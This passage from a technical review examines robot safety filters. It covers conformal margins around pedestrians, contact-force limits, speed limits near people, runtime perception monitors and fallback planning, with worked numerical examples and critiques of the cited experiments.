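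The term r_T is roughly 1.57C divided by the natural logarithm of T, where C is a tuning constant, so it shrinks to zero very slowly. With C = 1 and ten steps a second, r_T is still 15 percentage points after an hour, and halving it would take about four years. A smaller C reduces r_T but makes the margins infinite sooner. No action can pass the check while a margin is infinite, so those steps count in the last term. The theorem doesn't limit the last two terms, and the reported results don't give their values. Even if the rate of insufficient clearance were exactly 5 per cent, that would allow three minutes of it in every hour, possibly all at once.

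Guo and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a 10 m square among 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians who walked towards it, across its path or in random directions. They ran ten trials of each of the nine combinations. CoCoNav reached the goal in 83 of the 90 runs and collided in two. The baselines did much worse in dense crowds:

- With 12 people crossing its path, MPPI, a planner that samples many possible paths, reached the goal once in ten runs and collided in all of them.
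- With eight people walking towards it, an adaptive conformal planner that enforces its margins as hard limits took 102 seconds against CoCoNav's 39, and mostly ran out of time.

Ten trials per setting are too few to distinguish the better methods from one another. With eight people walking in random directions, CoCoNav collided in one of ten runs in the main comparison and two of ten in a later test. A simpler rule for adapting the margins also had two collisions in the later test and was less than a second slower. Checking the plan afterwards increased the smallest distance to a person from 0.52 to 0.56 m, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The team also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot but reported no success or collision counts. The calibration doesn't account for errors in perception or in the robot's own position.

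### Filters that infer what a person intends

A filter can be less cautious if it takes into account what the robot will learn about a person as they interact. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, simulated a car that meets someone crossing the road, either on foot or on a Segway. Someone on foot moves at up to 2 m/s along the main direction of travel, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s. The car keeps a belief about the person's type and where they are heading. When its belief in one type falls below 20 per cent, the filter stops allowing for that type's speeds. Ruling out the Segway shortens the distance the filter must allow for over 3 s from 24 to 6 m, so if the car is wrong, the rider could travel 18 m further than the filter expected.

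The filter computes its reachability value over the physical state and the belief together, using a neural network because there are 18 variables. In 1,000 runs against an opponent trained to cause collisions, it was safe in 94.3 per cent and finished its task in 99.8 per cent. A similar filter without the belief was safe in 77.7 per cent and finished in 37.6 per cent. In theory, the filter without the belief should be safer because it allows for every action the opponent could take, but both filters were learned approximations. The opponent had learned to keep the robot uncertain by moving ambiguously.

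Hu ran 20,000 ten-second simulations, of which 438 were unsafe, and certified the filter as safe in 97.34 per cent of cases. The robot's inference failed in 475 runs, meaning that the person did something the filter had ruled out, and 338 of these runs were unsafe. Only 100 of the other 19,525 runs were unsafe.

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would hold, and certified the filter only where it did. The classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of starting situations. In the rest, there were 107 failures in 20,000 runs, and the certified figure rose to 99.21 per cent. Without the classifier, the filter would have had to reject many more situations to reach the same safety level. In a rejected situation, the robot must hand control to a person or use a more cautious filter, and the certificate does not cover what happens then.

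The certificate covers one fixed opponent in simulation and assumes that the filter's interventions don't change how people behave. Hu argues that ordinary people should be less dangerous than an opponent trained to cause collisions. That is plausible for deliberate behaviour, but someone who stumbles may do something that the opponent never tried.

### From test crowds to real people

Recorded walks capture real human motion but not people's reactions to the robot. The coffee-spill test is good evidence that β responds quickly when a person takes a detour, but it can't reveal what happens when a person and a robot both step to the same side.

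People in simulated crowds react to the robot, but they follow a rule that someone wrote. Huang and colleagues used one such rule, ORCA, both to calibrate their method and to move the people in the test. They suggest that this is why one round of calibration worked as well as ten. They expect real people to require more rounds, and they leave tests with real crowds to future work. People simulated with ORCA also always try to avoid collisions, while a real person looking at a phone may not.

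These experiments give little evidence about children. A child who runs at 3 m/s is 1.5 m outside the worst-case circle for a 1.5 m/s walker after one second, and 4.5 m outside it after three. A designer can correct this by assuming a higher speed, just as industrial standards set an assumed speed for sensors, and the circle then also covers every change of direction. A designer who uses a forecast instead has no single number to correct. If children make up 2 per cent of the people a robot meets, a margin with 95 per cent coverage can fail for every child.

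The simulations also assume that a person stays upright, which isn't true after a fall. They model the person as a disc with a radius of 0.25 m in CoCoNav and 0.4 m in Huang and colleagues' tests, but an adult lying on the floor extends about 0.85 m from the centre of the body. With CoCoNav's radius, the outermost 0.6 m lies outside the disc, so the robot could predict the centre perfectly and still drive over the person's legs. A worst-case circle that starts from the same disc and grows at 1.5 m/s takes 0.4 s to cover the whole body, so it doesn't protect the legs from a robot already next to them.

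## Unknown forces and materials in contact

The filters described so far treat contact as the failure to prevent. A robot that inserts a plug, wipes a table or takes a block from someone's hand has to touch things, so its filter must limit how hard it presses. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that commanding a position inside a stiff surface produces a large force, so positions alone are not enough to judge safety.

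Many surfaces behave roughly like springs, so pressing a distance δ into one produces a force F = kδ, where k is its stiffness. A position error of 2 mm would hardly matter when driving around a pillar, but in contact it causes a force error of 20 N on a surface of 10 N/mm and 100 N on one of 50 N/mm. A camera can measure where the surface is, but not its stiffness, its friction or the weight of what is inside a closed box.

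The force also starts abruptly. A simple force barrier is h = F_max − F, where F_max is the highest permitted force. If F is the measured force, h stays at its maximum until the moment of touch and gives no warning. An arm with a moving mass of 4 kg that hits a surface with a stiffness of 10 N/mm reaches its peak force about 31 ms after contact, roughly the time between two frames of an ordinary camera. Zhang and colleagues add that the equations of motion switch as the robot goes from free movement to impact, sticking or sliding, and that a single smooth barrier function often does not stay valid across these switches.

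### Turning a force limit into a position limit

If the stiffness k is known, a force limit F_max can be enforced as a limit on the depth δ, because the force stays below F_max as long as δ stays below F_max/k. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (Dickson, Pacheco Garcia et al., 2025) uses this relation in a filter for a soft arm driven by air pressure. The barrier function is the distance from the arm's tip to the deepest permitted position, and a quadratic program corrects the pressure commands.

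In the hardware test, the arm pushed against a flexible plastic sheet attached to a force gauge. Without the filter, the force exceeded the limit by 21 per cent. With the filter, the force peaked at 91 per cent of the limit under one tuning and 83 per cent under another, and under the most cautious tuning the arm almost never touched the sheet. The researchers had measured the sheet's stiffness with weights and adjusted its position by hand, so the test shows that the filter works when the stiffness and position are accurate. The barrier covers only the arm's tip, and in some tests other parts of the arm touched the sheet.

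Suppose the force limit is 20 N and the filter assumes a surface stiffness of 10 N/mm, so it permits the robot to press 2 mm into the surface. If the stiffness is really 50 N/mm, the force reaches 100 N. If the stiffness is right but the surface is 2 mm nearer than estimated, the force reaches 40 N. With both errors, it reaches 200 N.

A designer can plan for the stiffest surface, as for the worst floor or the largest position error, but the robot may then be unable to do its task. At a stiffness of 50 N/mm, the robot is allowed to press only 0.4 mm into the surface. If the surface's position is uncertain by 2 mm, the robot has to stop 1.6 mm short of the estimated surface and may never touch the real one.

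Impedance control avoids much of this problem by making the arm itself behave like a soft spring. If the arm's stiffness is k_r and the commanded position lies δ beyond the surface, the two springs share the distance and the force is

F = δ·k·k_r/(k + k_r).

With an arm stiffness of k_r = 1 N/mm, a command 2 mm too deep produces 1.8 N on the softer surface and 2.0 N on the stiffer one, so the unknown surface stiffness barely affects the force. But the arm is less precise, since 5 N of friction can push it 5 mm off course. A soft arm can also still hit hard if it arrives fast, because its moving mass carries energy.

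Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, combined impedance control with a safety filter and a correction learned while the arm moves. They simulated a seven-joint arm and gave the controller a model of it that was wrong by up to 50 per cent in each physical parameter and left out friction. The controller kept every joint within its position and speed limits while a simulated person pushed the hand, and an uncorrected impedance controller did not. The method mainly addresses errors in the model of the robot itself, and its barrier doesn't limit the contact force. It also assumes that a sensor measures that force, and a sensor in the wrist would not register a push on the elbow.

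### Smoothed models of contact

A filter can also predict the force with a physics simulator instead of a single stiffness. Simulators often describe contact with three conditions: the gap φ between two objects is never negative, the force γ between them is never negative, and φγ = 0, so there is a force only when the gap is closed. This abrupt switch makes it hard to calculate how a small change in the command would change the force. Many simulators therefore replace the last condition with φγ = κ, where κ is a small positive number. The force is then κ/φ, which rises smoothly as the objects approach. A smaller κ makes the rise more abrupt and the model closer to real contact.

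Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026) built a filter on a smoothed contact model in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*. At each step, the filter computes the force the nominal command would cause, estimates how that force changes with the command, and solves a quadratic program that keeps the predicted force below a limit.

When the researchers simulated a box on the floor with a force limit of 0.25 N, only one of four values of κ kept the force within the limit. Both larger and smaller values led to violations, even though lowering κ made the model sharper and reduced the error in the predicted force. The formula γ = κ/φ shows how this can happen. If halving κ also halves the gap at which the box settles, the force stays the same, and if the gap shrinks by more than half, the force rises. The gap depends on the whole loop of filter, command and motion, so lowering κ can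 either raise or lower the force.

Tests of 20 values of κ on four simulated systems confirmed this. For a one-legged hopper, safety increased steadily as the model became smoother. A box tipped over its edge was safe at small and large κ but not in between. The safety margin for an object pushed across a plane varied irregularly with κ. The box on the floor failed at a middle range of values, although in the earlier test only a middle value had succeeded.

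The researchers therefore choose κ by a test that concentrates on states near the force limit:

1. For each candidate κ, simulate many short runs from slightly varied states and commands, using the ordinary filter.
2. Record the margins that the filter predicted, and how far each prediction was too optimistic.
3. Take a low value of the predicted margins (the 10th percentile) and subtract a high value of the optimistic errors (the 90th percentile).
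4. Discard any κ for which the result is negative or the simulator failed, and choose the one with the highest result.

They then add a fixed margin, again taken from the recorded errors, to the barrier condition. If no prediction is optimistic by more than this margin, the force in the smoothed model provably stays within the limit. The table compares the filters at the chosen κ.

| Simulated system | Peak force above limit, no filter (%) | Peak force above limit, ordinary filter (%) | Violation rate, ordinary filter (%) | Violation rate, fixed margin (%) |
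|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the floor | 21 | 0.1 | 34.5 | 0 |
| Object pushed across a plane | 33 | under 0.1 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Box tipped over its edge | 21 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| One-legged hopper | 8 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0 |

Both tasks also succeeded with the margin but failed with the ordinary filter. With the margin, the box tipped over as intended and the hopper crossed the terrain without falling. The size of the margin matters, though. When Lee and colleagues set it to the 85th percentile of the recorded errors, the hopper stayed within its limit, but the pushed object still exceeded its limit 2 per cent of the time.

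The ordinary filter often exceeded the limit, but by at most 0.9 per cent. The simulation used the same smoothed model as the filter, so these violations came from an approximation in the calculation. The tests don't cover wrong stiffness or friction values, which could cause much larger errors. Lee and colleagues also derived an allowance for the difference between smoothed and sharp contact, but didn't test it. It equals the moving mass times the largest possible difference in speed after contact, divided by the time step. For a 10 g box, a difference of 0.1 m/s and a step of 10 ms, the allowance is 0.1 N, or 40 per cent of the box's 0.25 N limit.

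### Objects of unknown weight and friction

A gripper has to squeeze hard enough to hold an object and gently enough not to break it. With two fingers, each must press with at least the object's weight divided by twice the friction coefficient. For a 0.25 kg box and a coefficient of 0.5, that is about 2.5 N. If the box might weigh as much as 0.5 kg and the coefficient might be as low as 0.25, each finger must press with 9.8 N to be sure of holding it. If the box breaks at 8 N, no grip is safe for every possibility, and the robot has to find out more before lifting.

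In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) simulated a version of this problem. A learned policy makes one robot arm pick up a box and hand it to another, and the box's mass and its friction against the grippers are uncertain. The filter scores each moment from 0 (safe) to 1 (failure), based on how close the grip is to slipping or how close the motors are to their torque limits, whichever is worse.

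Simulating the whole plan for every combination of mass and friction would take too long. With the researchers' grid of 48 by 48 combinations and a simulator that ran 1.8 times faster than real time, a 10-second plan would need about three and a half hours on one processor thread. The filter instead simulates the whole plan once with the most likely values and picks the riskiest moments. It then recomputes only a single time step at each of those moments for every combination, and averages the scores, weighted by each combination's probability. A plan passes if every average is below 0.75.

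The grip was most at risk when the robot lifted the box, with an average score of 0.733. The motors were most at risk when they stopped the box's downward motion just after the handover, with a score of 0.781, so the filter rejected the plan. The researchers then imitated the effect of a probing action, such as a careful test lift, by narrowing the range of masses and frictions. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the plan passed.

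The filter can therefore distinguish a plan that is too risky from one that only lacks information, which a fixed margin can't do. But the simulated robot performed no probing action, and the researchers chose a favourable outcome, with a lighter box and better friction. An average can also hide a serious risk. If the box has a 30 per cent chance of slipping (a score of 1) and otherwise scores 0.6, the average is 0.72 and the plan passes. Each recomputed step starts from the predicted position of the most likely box, although a much heavier one might already have slipped. Johansson and colleagues claim no absolute guarantee, and their method has no fallback policy for rejected plans.

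### How fast a robot may move when it might hit someone

Some robots may touch people as long as the contact is harmless. Engineers call this power and force limiting, and industrial standards set the limits for each part of the body. A speed limit follows from the energy of the collision. Let v be the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, and μ their effective mass,

μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H),

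where m_R is the robot's moving mass and m_H the mass of the body part. The energy available to compress the body is ½μv². A spring of stiffness k that reaches a force F has absorbed F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives F = v√(μk), so the force stays within F_max if

v ≤ F_max/√(μk).

The formula treats the body as a simple spring and ignores any further push from the motors.

If the body part is free to move away, its small mass m_H keeps μ small. If it is trapped against a fixed surface, m_H is effectively infinite and μ equals the robot's whole moving mass. The table uses invented values of 4 kg for the robot, 1 kg for the body part, 10 N/mm for the stiffness and 100 N for the force limit.

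| | Free body part | Clamped body part |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass (kg) | 0.8 | 4 |
| Speed limit (m/s) | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Force at that speed if the stiffness is really 50 N/mm (N) | 224 | 224 |
| Force at that speed if the robot also carries 4 kg (N) | 105 | 141 |

Underestimating the stiffness by a factor of five makes the contact force 2.2 times too high. An unknown load barely changes the force on a free hand, because the hand's own mass dominates the effective mass, but it adds 41 per cent to the force on a clamped hand. Mistaking a clamped hand for a free one, and therefore moving at 1.12 m/s, also produces a force of 224 N.

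If a robot hits a free hand, the contact ends when the hand moves away, but a clamped hand stays under load until the robot retreats. Braking to a stop, the usual backup policy in earlier sections, can therefore leave the person trapped.

### A filter beneath a diffusion policy

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, applied such limits to learned policies that work within reach of people. Their filter, PACS, computes a smooth path through the sequence of movements that the policy generates. A thousand times a second, it runs the same kind of check as model predictive shielding, with a stop along this path as the backup policy. The check passes if the robot and the person cannot reach the same place, or if the robot's kinetic energy there would be too low to cause harm.

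PACS only slows the robot and never steers it off its path, because a diffusion policy can behave unpredictably in positions unlike those in its training data. In a task where the robot sorted blocks while a person reached for others, it succeeded in 80 per cent of 30 runs with PACS and 43 per cent with a CBF filter that pushed the arm aside. Across four combinations of task and policy on a real arm, average success was 80 per cent with PACS and 79 per cent without any filter. The robot violated the safety condition 56 per cent of the time without a filter and never with PACS. A violation means that a harmful collision could happen, so the 56 per cent is not an injury rate, and the paper reports no measured impact forces. The counted runs of a feeding task used a printed face instead of a person.

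The energy limit for a hand was 0.265 J if it was free and 0.014 J if it was clamped. For a robot with a moving mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.36 and 0.08 m/s. The filter therefore needs to detect whether there is something behind the hand, since applying the free-hand limit to a clamped hand would allow 19 times the permitted energy.

The guarantee also assumes that errors in the measured positions of people and objects stay within a known bound. Suppose a hand is 3 cm closer than that bound allows for, and the 4 kg robot is braking at 2 m/s² to reach the permitted energy by the expected point of contact. It hits the hand with 0.24 J more than planned. For a free hand that is nearly twice the limit, and for a clamped one about 18 times.

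## Noticing that perception has failed and falling back

The margins described so far depend on values that engineers fixed before the robot set off, such as a bound on the position error, but conditions can change after that. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, steered using position estimates from a neural network trained on images of clear mornings. In all 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately went wrong, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

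A runtime monitor is software that checks whether a robot's information is still good enough to act on while the robot is working. If it isn't, the monitor raises an alarm that starts a fallback, which is a prepared response such as braking, landing or keeping a larger margin. The monitor can fail to raise an alarm when there is a failure (a missed alarm) or raise one when there isn't (a false alarm).

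### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1 camera frame in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of bad frames and 1 per cent of good ones. In a million frames, it flags 99 of the 100 bad frames and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are correct. At ten frames a second, a bad frame comes about every 17 minutes and a false alarm about every ten seconds. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about 1 good frame in 10,000.

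Waiting for three flagged frames in a row before falling back helps if bad frames come in long stretches and false alarms are independent from frame to frame. If those stretches last ten frames, about 99 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Waiting helps much less if something harmless, such as low sun, triggers the monitor for several seconds at a time.

### How much time an alarm leaves

After perception fails, the robot must raise an alarm and complete its fallback within the time it can stay safe without new information. Suppose a drone hovering 1 m from a wall loses its position estimate, and wind pushes it towards the wall at a third of a metre per second. It would hit the wall after 3 seconds, so if landing takes 2 seconds, the monitor has 1 second to raise the alarm. If the drone started 0.5 m from the wall, it would hit after 1.5 seconds and could not land in time even if the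 alarm were instant.

A moving robot has less time. Suppose it drives at 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and last saw a person 4 m ahead who may walk towards it at 1.5 m/s. By the sight-distance rule for blind corners, the gap shrinks by 2.5 m while the robot brakes. The remaining 1.5 m closes at 3.5 m/s, so the robot must start braking within 0.43 seconds of the last good frame. Waiting for three flagged frames at ten frames a second takes 0.3 seconds of that time. A monitor that averages its score over a second would probably react too late.

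### Comparing sensors and predictions

The simplest monitor compares two sensors that measure the same distance. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.14 m, so an alarm threshold of 0.42 m gives few false alarms. But if one sensor reads 0.4 m short, the difference exceeds the threshold in fewer than half of the readings. The comparison also doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong. A third sensor can identify it, unless a condition such as fog affects two of them.

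Extra sensors also add cost. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need them. The paper cites the Japanese lunar lander Resilience, which landed hard in June 2025 after its laser range finder began to give wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres. The software predicts what simple checks, such as counting the recognisable points in an image, would show under each possible fault, then chooses movements that help to tell the faults apart. For example, a camera that finds few points may be damaged or may be facing a blank surface. Turning it can show which, but the robot may not have time to do so.

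Another kind of monitor checks the residual, the difference between a measurement and what the state estimator predicted. It detects sudden errors better than gradual ones. Suppose a Kalman filter moves its estimate halfway to each measurement, and a sensor suddenly starts reading 0.4 m short. The first residual is 0.4 m, but by the fourth reading it is only 0.05 m, because the estimate has moved toward the faulty readings and is now 0.35 m wrong. If the sensor's error instead grows by 1 cm per reading, the residual never exceeds 2 cm. After 40 readings the estimate is 0.39 m wrong, but no residual has been large enough to trigger a monitor that checks only the size of each one.

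A bank of observers extends this idea by running several estimators at once, each assuming a different fault. Peng, Cox and Clark (2025) designed one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose built-in odometry drifts as it walks, in *Humanoid Localization and Fault Tolerant Control via Nested Control Barrier Functions*. An extended Kalman filter first reduces the drift by combining the odometry with data from the inertial sensors and joint encoders. The observers then produce residuals for the case where all sensors are healthy and for cases where a sensor is biased. The software compares these residuals with error bounds to choose a case, and the safety filter enforces that case's own CBF, with larger margins for more severe faults. In simulations with lasting biases in the position measurements, the controller avoided collisions.

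A bank of observers, each assuming a different fault, can only recognise the faults it includes, and only if they affect the sensor readings differently. Suppose a robot has two position sensors, reading 1.6 m and 2.0 m. An observer that assumes the first reads 0.4 m short fits the data as well as one that assumes the second reads 0.4 m long. A safety filter that keeps the robot from crossing a line further ahead must then use 2.0 m as the robot's position.

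### Scoring how unfamiliar the input is

When a camera is the only source of information, a monitor can instead use out-of-distribution detection, which scores how much an image differs from the training data. But as Farid and colleagues point out, a very unusual scene can be harmless, so such a score can raise many false alarms.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to reduce these with FIPER, a monitor for learned policies. It raises an alarm only when two scores are high over a short period:

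- **Unfamiliar observations.** A network learns from successful runs to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. It imitates poorly on observations unlike those runs, so a large mismatch means an unfamiliar observation.
- **Uncertain actions.** The software samples many action sequences from the policy and measures their entropy, or how evenly they scatter over the possible actions. Variance would be misleading here, because passing an obstacle on the left and on the right can both be good options although they lie far apart.

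Requiring both scores to indicate a failure reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If each score alone caught 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of successful runs, and the two were independent, the combination would catch 81 per cent and wrongly flag 0.25 per cent. FIPER sets its thresholds by conformal prediction on successful runs only. As with UNISafe, this limits false alarms but not missed failures.

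*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that look for inconsistent behaviour or a lack of progress on the task. The monitors don't need examples of failure, but a lack of progress shows up only after something has gone wrong.

To bound the rate of missed alarms, engineers need recorded dangerous situations. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows that a few are enough. If a team has 30 and sets the threshold just low enough to raise an alarm in all of them, the rank argument behind conformal prediction implies that the chance of missing a new dangerous situation is at most 1/31, or 3.2 per cent. This bound is again an average over calibration sets. For one fixed monitor, 30 alarms in 30 dangerous situations are still consistent with a missed-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent.

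The bound also applies to each situation separately, so misses may cluster. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. They found no strong correlation between misses in two driving datasets. Their false-alarm rates were below 1 per cent in many tests, but most alarms would still be false at the base rate in the example above.

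### ATOM-CBF: a wider margin instead of an alarm

A monitor doesn't have to trigger a stop. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, use the unfamiliarity score to set the margin of a measurement-robust CBF, which otherwise relies on a fixed error bound. The method works as follows:

1. Collect calibration data with known true states, from the same conditions as the training data. Compute the score of each input.
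2. Discard inputs whose scores are more than one standard deviation from the average.
3. For each state variable, find the largest ratio of estimation error to score among the remaining inputs.
4. While the robot runs, multiply these ratios by the score of the current input and combine the results into one error bound ε. The filter uses this bound in the measurement-robust condition.

The robot doesn't need to know its true state during operation, so the margin can grow in conditions nobody has collected data for. But the error might grow faster than the score, and Yun and Azizan don't claim a formal guarantee.

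The experiments compared two scores for how unfamiliar an input is. A deep ensemble trains five networks and uses the variance of their outputs. SCOD uses a single network and compares its sensitivity to the new input with a compressed record of its sensitivity to the training data. In the first test, a simulated F1Tenth (a small race car) had to get past an obstacle using a laser scanner. Its network was trained on round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m. The unfamiliar obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each row of the table gives the results of 1,000 runs.

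| Filter and obstacles | Reached goal (%) | Got stuck (%) | Collided (%) | True distance within margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF, familiar | 100 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary CBF, unfamiliar | 63.6 | 18.4 | 18.0 | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD, unfamiliar | 96.1 | 3.9 | 0 | 20.6 |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble, unfamiliar | 33.7 | 66.3 | 0 | 70.3 |

The published calibration figures help explain why the ensemble left the car stuck so often. On familiar inputs, both scores give an ε of about 0.2. On unfamiliar inputs, the SCOD score rises about 2.5-fold, which raises ε to about 0.44, while the ensemble's score often rises tenfold or more, which raises ε to at least 2. With the researchers' settings, a stationary car satisfies the filter's condition only if its heading clears the edge of the obstacle by at least ε radians. On unfamiliar inputs, that is about 25 degrees with SCOD and at least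 115 degrees with the ensemble, so with the ensemble the car would have to turn almost away from its goal. Part of the ensemble's larger increase may come from using the variance, which grows ninefold when the networks' disagreement triples.

With SCOD, the true distance was within the margin only about a fifth of the time, so the measurement-robust theorem can't explain why there were no collisions. One possible reason is that the barrier forbids the car to point at the obstacle at any distance. The filters also received the obstacle's correct radius, although size was among the changes from the training data.

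The second test used a simulated Unitree Go2 with a colour camera. Its network had learned from high-contrast scenes with a sphere, and the unfamiliar runs used a 1 m cube in simulated fog. The nominal controller steered towards the obstacle. With the ordinary CBF, the robot collided in 2 of 100 familiar runs and 97 of 100 unfamiliar ones. With ATOM-CBF, it never collided, whichever score the filter used. The robot had no goal to reach, however, so a filter that kept it still would have done equally well.

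Step 2 discards outliers because some calibration inputs have a very low score but a sizeable error, which inflates the ratio. When the researchers kept nearly all inputs, the ratio for distance more than doubled and the success rate with SCOD fell from 96.1 to 28.3 per cent. But the discarded inputs are the ones whose low scores don't reflect their errors, so the method performs well partly because it leaves them out.

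### Planning the fallback before the alarm

Many systems switch to a fallback without checking whether it is safe at that moment. Sinha and colleagues note that earlier work often assumed the fallback would always be safe. For example, a drone that lands as soon as its camera fails may come down on a busy road.

Their method, fallback-safe predictive control, divides the robot's information into two parts. The position estimate from the camera can fail, while other measurements, such as the drone's speed and tilt, stay correct. A recovery set is a set of states in which the robot can remain safely using only the reliable measurements. For the drone, it might be every landed position off the road. At each step, the software does the following:

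1. It computes a nominal plan towards the goal and a fallback plan that uses only the reliable measurements.
2. It requires the fallback plan to reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every disturbance and every camera error within the normal bound.
3. It requires both plans to begin with the same command, and executes that command.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan.

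The robot never takes a step that would leave it without a way to recover. For example, if a drone would have no safe fallback after crossing the edge of a road, it slows down and waits until it has found one that reaches the far side.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a 2 m wide strip of ground where it was not allowed to land, and its vision failed on the way. It first kept a landing place available on the near side, then slowed, and switched to one on the far side once it could reach it. A baseline that planned its fallback only after the failure crashed in the strip. In another simulation, vision failed during a landing. The drone with a prepared fallback flew away into open space, while one that assumed its vision would keep working crashed. Both are single scenarios that illustrate the method, and in both the researchers gave the drone a perfect failure monitor.

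For an imperfect monitor, they calibrate the alarm on recorded runs that contain a perception failure. They use only the first faulty step of each run, so the steps within a run don't have to be independent. If A runs contain a failure and the monitor's setting is δ, the probability of missing one is at most

δ + 1/(A + 1) + TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much failures in use differ from the recorded ones, from 0 (identical) to 1. With 99 failures and a setting of 4 per cent, the bound is 5 per cent if nothing has changed. If TV is 0.2, it rises to 25 per cent, and a team usually can't measure TV for a new site. A total limit of 5 per cent needs at least 20 recorded failures, since with fewer the monitor would have to raise the alarm all the time.

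The theorem requires the alarm to go off no later than the first faulty step. If it goes off one step later, the robot may start a fallback plan computed from a wrong position. A monitor that waits for three flagged frames before raising the alarm would break this condition, unless the plan allowed for the delay.

### When the fallback does harm

A monitor can do more harm than good if its fallback is even slightly dangerous. In the base-rate example of a million frames, suppose that a bad frame causes an accident 1 per cent of the time if the robot doesn't fall back. Without a monitor, the 100 bad frames cause one accident on average. With the monitor, only one bad frame goes unflagged, but the robot falls back 10,098 times. If the fallback causes an accident more than about once in 10,000 uses, the robot is more dangerous with the monitor than without it.

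Stopping can cause accidents. A robot might stop on a level crossing or with a person's hand clamped under its arm, and a two-legged robot falls over if it cuts power to its motors. In some accidents, an automatic safety function caused the harm by acting on wrong information.

The fallback may also depend on the sensor that has failed. Farid and colleagues suggest that a drone hover as a backup when its failure predictor raises an alarm, but a drone that has lost its position estimate can't tell that the wind is moving it unless another sensor measures its speed. Braking a wheeled robot requires less information, but steering round a person requires knowing where the person is.

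Some perception errors trigger no alarm, so the robot never starts its fallback. The misplaced wall described earlier produces normal residuals, two cameras with the same software fault agree, and a network can give a wrong output with high confidence for an ordinary-looking image.

### States that are safe without observations

*Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) addresses the case in which a robot suddenly stops receiving observations of a moving obstacle. The eyes-closed safety kernel is the set of states from which the robot can avoid the obstacle without ever observing it again, however the obstacle moves. It is computed by finding every state from which the robot can stay clear of the obstacle's reachable set at each later time. While its sensors work, the robot can pursue its task freely as long as it stays in the kernel. If they fail, it carries out a manoeuvre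 from the precomputed solution.

Consider a robot and a person on a line, with a gap D between them. The robot approaches at speed v, can brake and then reverse at b = 2 m/s², and can reverse faster than the person walks, which is at most w = 1.5 m/s. If it loses sight of the person, it must be retreating at 1.5 m/s before the gap closes, so it is in the kernel if

D ≥ (v + w)²/(2b).

At 2 m/s the robot needs a gap of 3.1 m, compared with 2.5 m if it only has to stop. The extra distance protects it from a person who keeps walking after the robot has stopped. At a distance of 1 m it may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, and within 0.56 m it must be backing away. As with OcclusionCBF, no gap keeps the robot safe indefinitely if the person walks faster than it can reverse. The robot also needs clear floor behind it.

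Laine and colleagues computed the kernel for two simulated cars, with top speeds of 4 for the robot and 3 for the other car. Over a horizon of 5 seconds, the unsafe states were those where the cars had already collided or where the robot was heading towards the other car and too close to turn away. Looking up the manoeuvre takes milliseconds, but the advance calculation on a grid is practical only for systems with few state variables. For obstacles that the robot has not yet detected, the same calculation can start from every position beyond the sensors' range.

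The kernel requires the robot to know its own state throughout, so it wouldn't protect the drone that loses its position. The researchers also assume that the robot notices the loss instantly. In the example on the line, a delay of 0.3 s at 2 m/s adds about 1 m to the gap the robot needs. A designer who knows the longest delay can include that distance.

An undetected perception error can still lead the robot out of the kernel. Suppose the software places a person 1 m away when the true distance is 0.6 m. The robot may then approach at 0.5 m/s, although the limit at the true distance is about 0.05 m/s. If its sensors fail at that moment and the person walks towards it, they collide at a closing speed of about 1.3 m/s, even though the robot starts its manoeuvre immediately.

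## Excessive caution and robots that freeze

Every margin described so far shrinks the set of commands the filter permits. Wide margins can leave it with none, which makes premise 4 false. Even when the premise holds, the robot may be too cautious to do its job.

### A corridor that closes

Conservatism is the extent to which a filter forbids safe actions. Infeasibility means that no permitted command exists, so the quadratic program has no solution. In a deadlock, a permitted command exists but the robot makes no progress.

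Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide drives along a corridor 1.2 m wide, which leaves 0.3 m on each side. If y is its sideways distance from the centre line, it is safe while y lies between −0.3 and 0.3 m. With an error bound ε, the filter has to keep the estimate ŷ within 0.3 − ε of the centre line. An ε of 0.1 m leaves 0.2 m of room on each side. An ε of 0.3 m effectively blocks the robot, because only ŷ = 0 is allowed and any disturbance moves the estimate off it. This happens even if the real error never exceeds 0.05 m, in which case the robot could drive down the middle with 0.25 m to spare.

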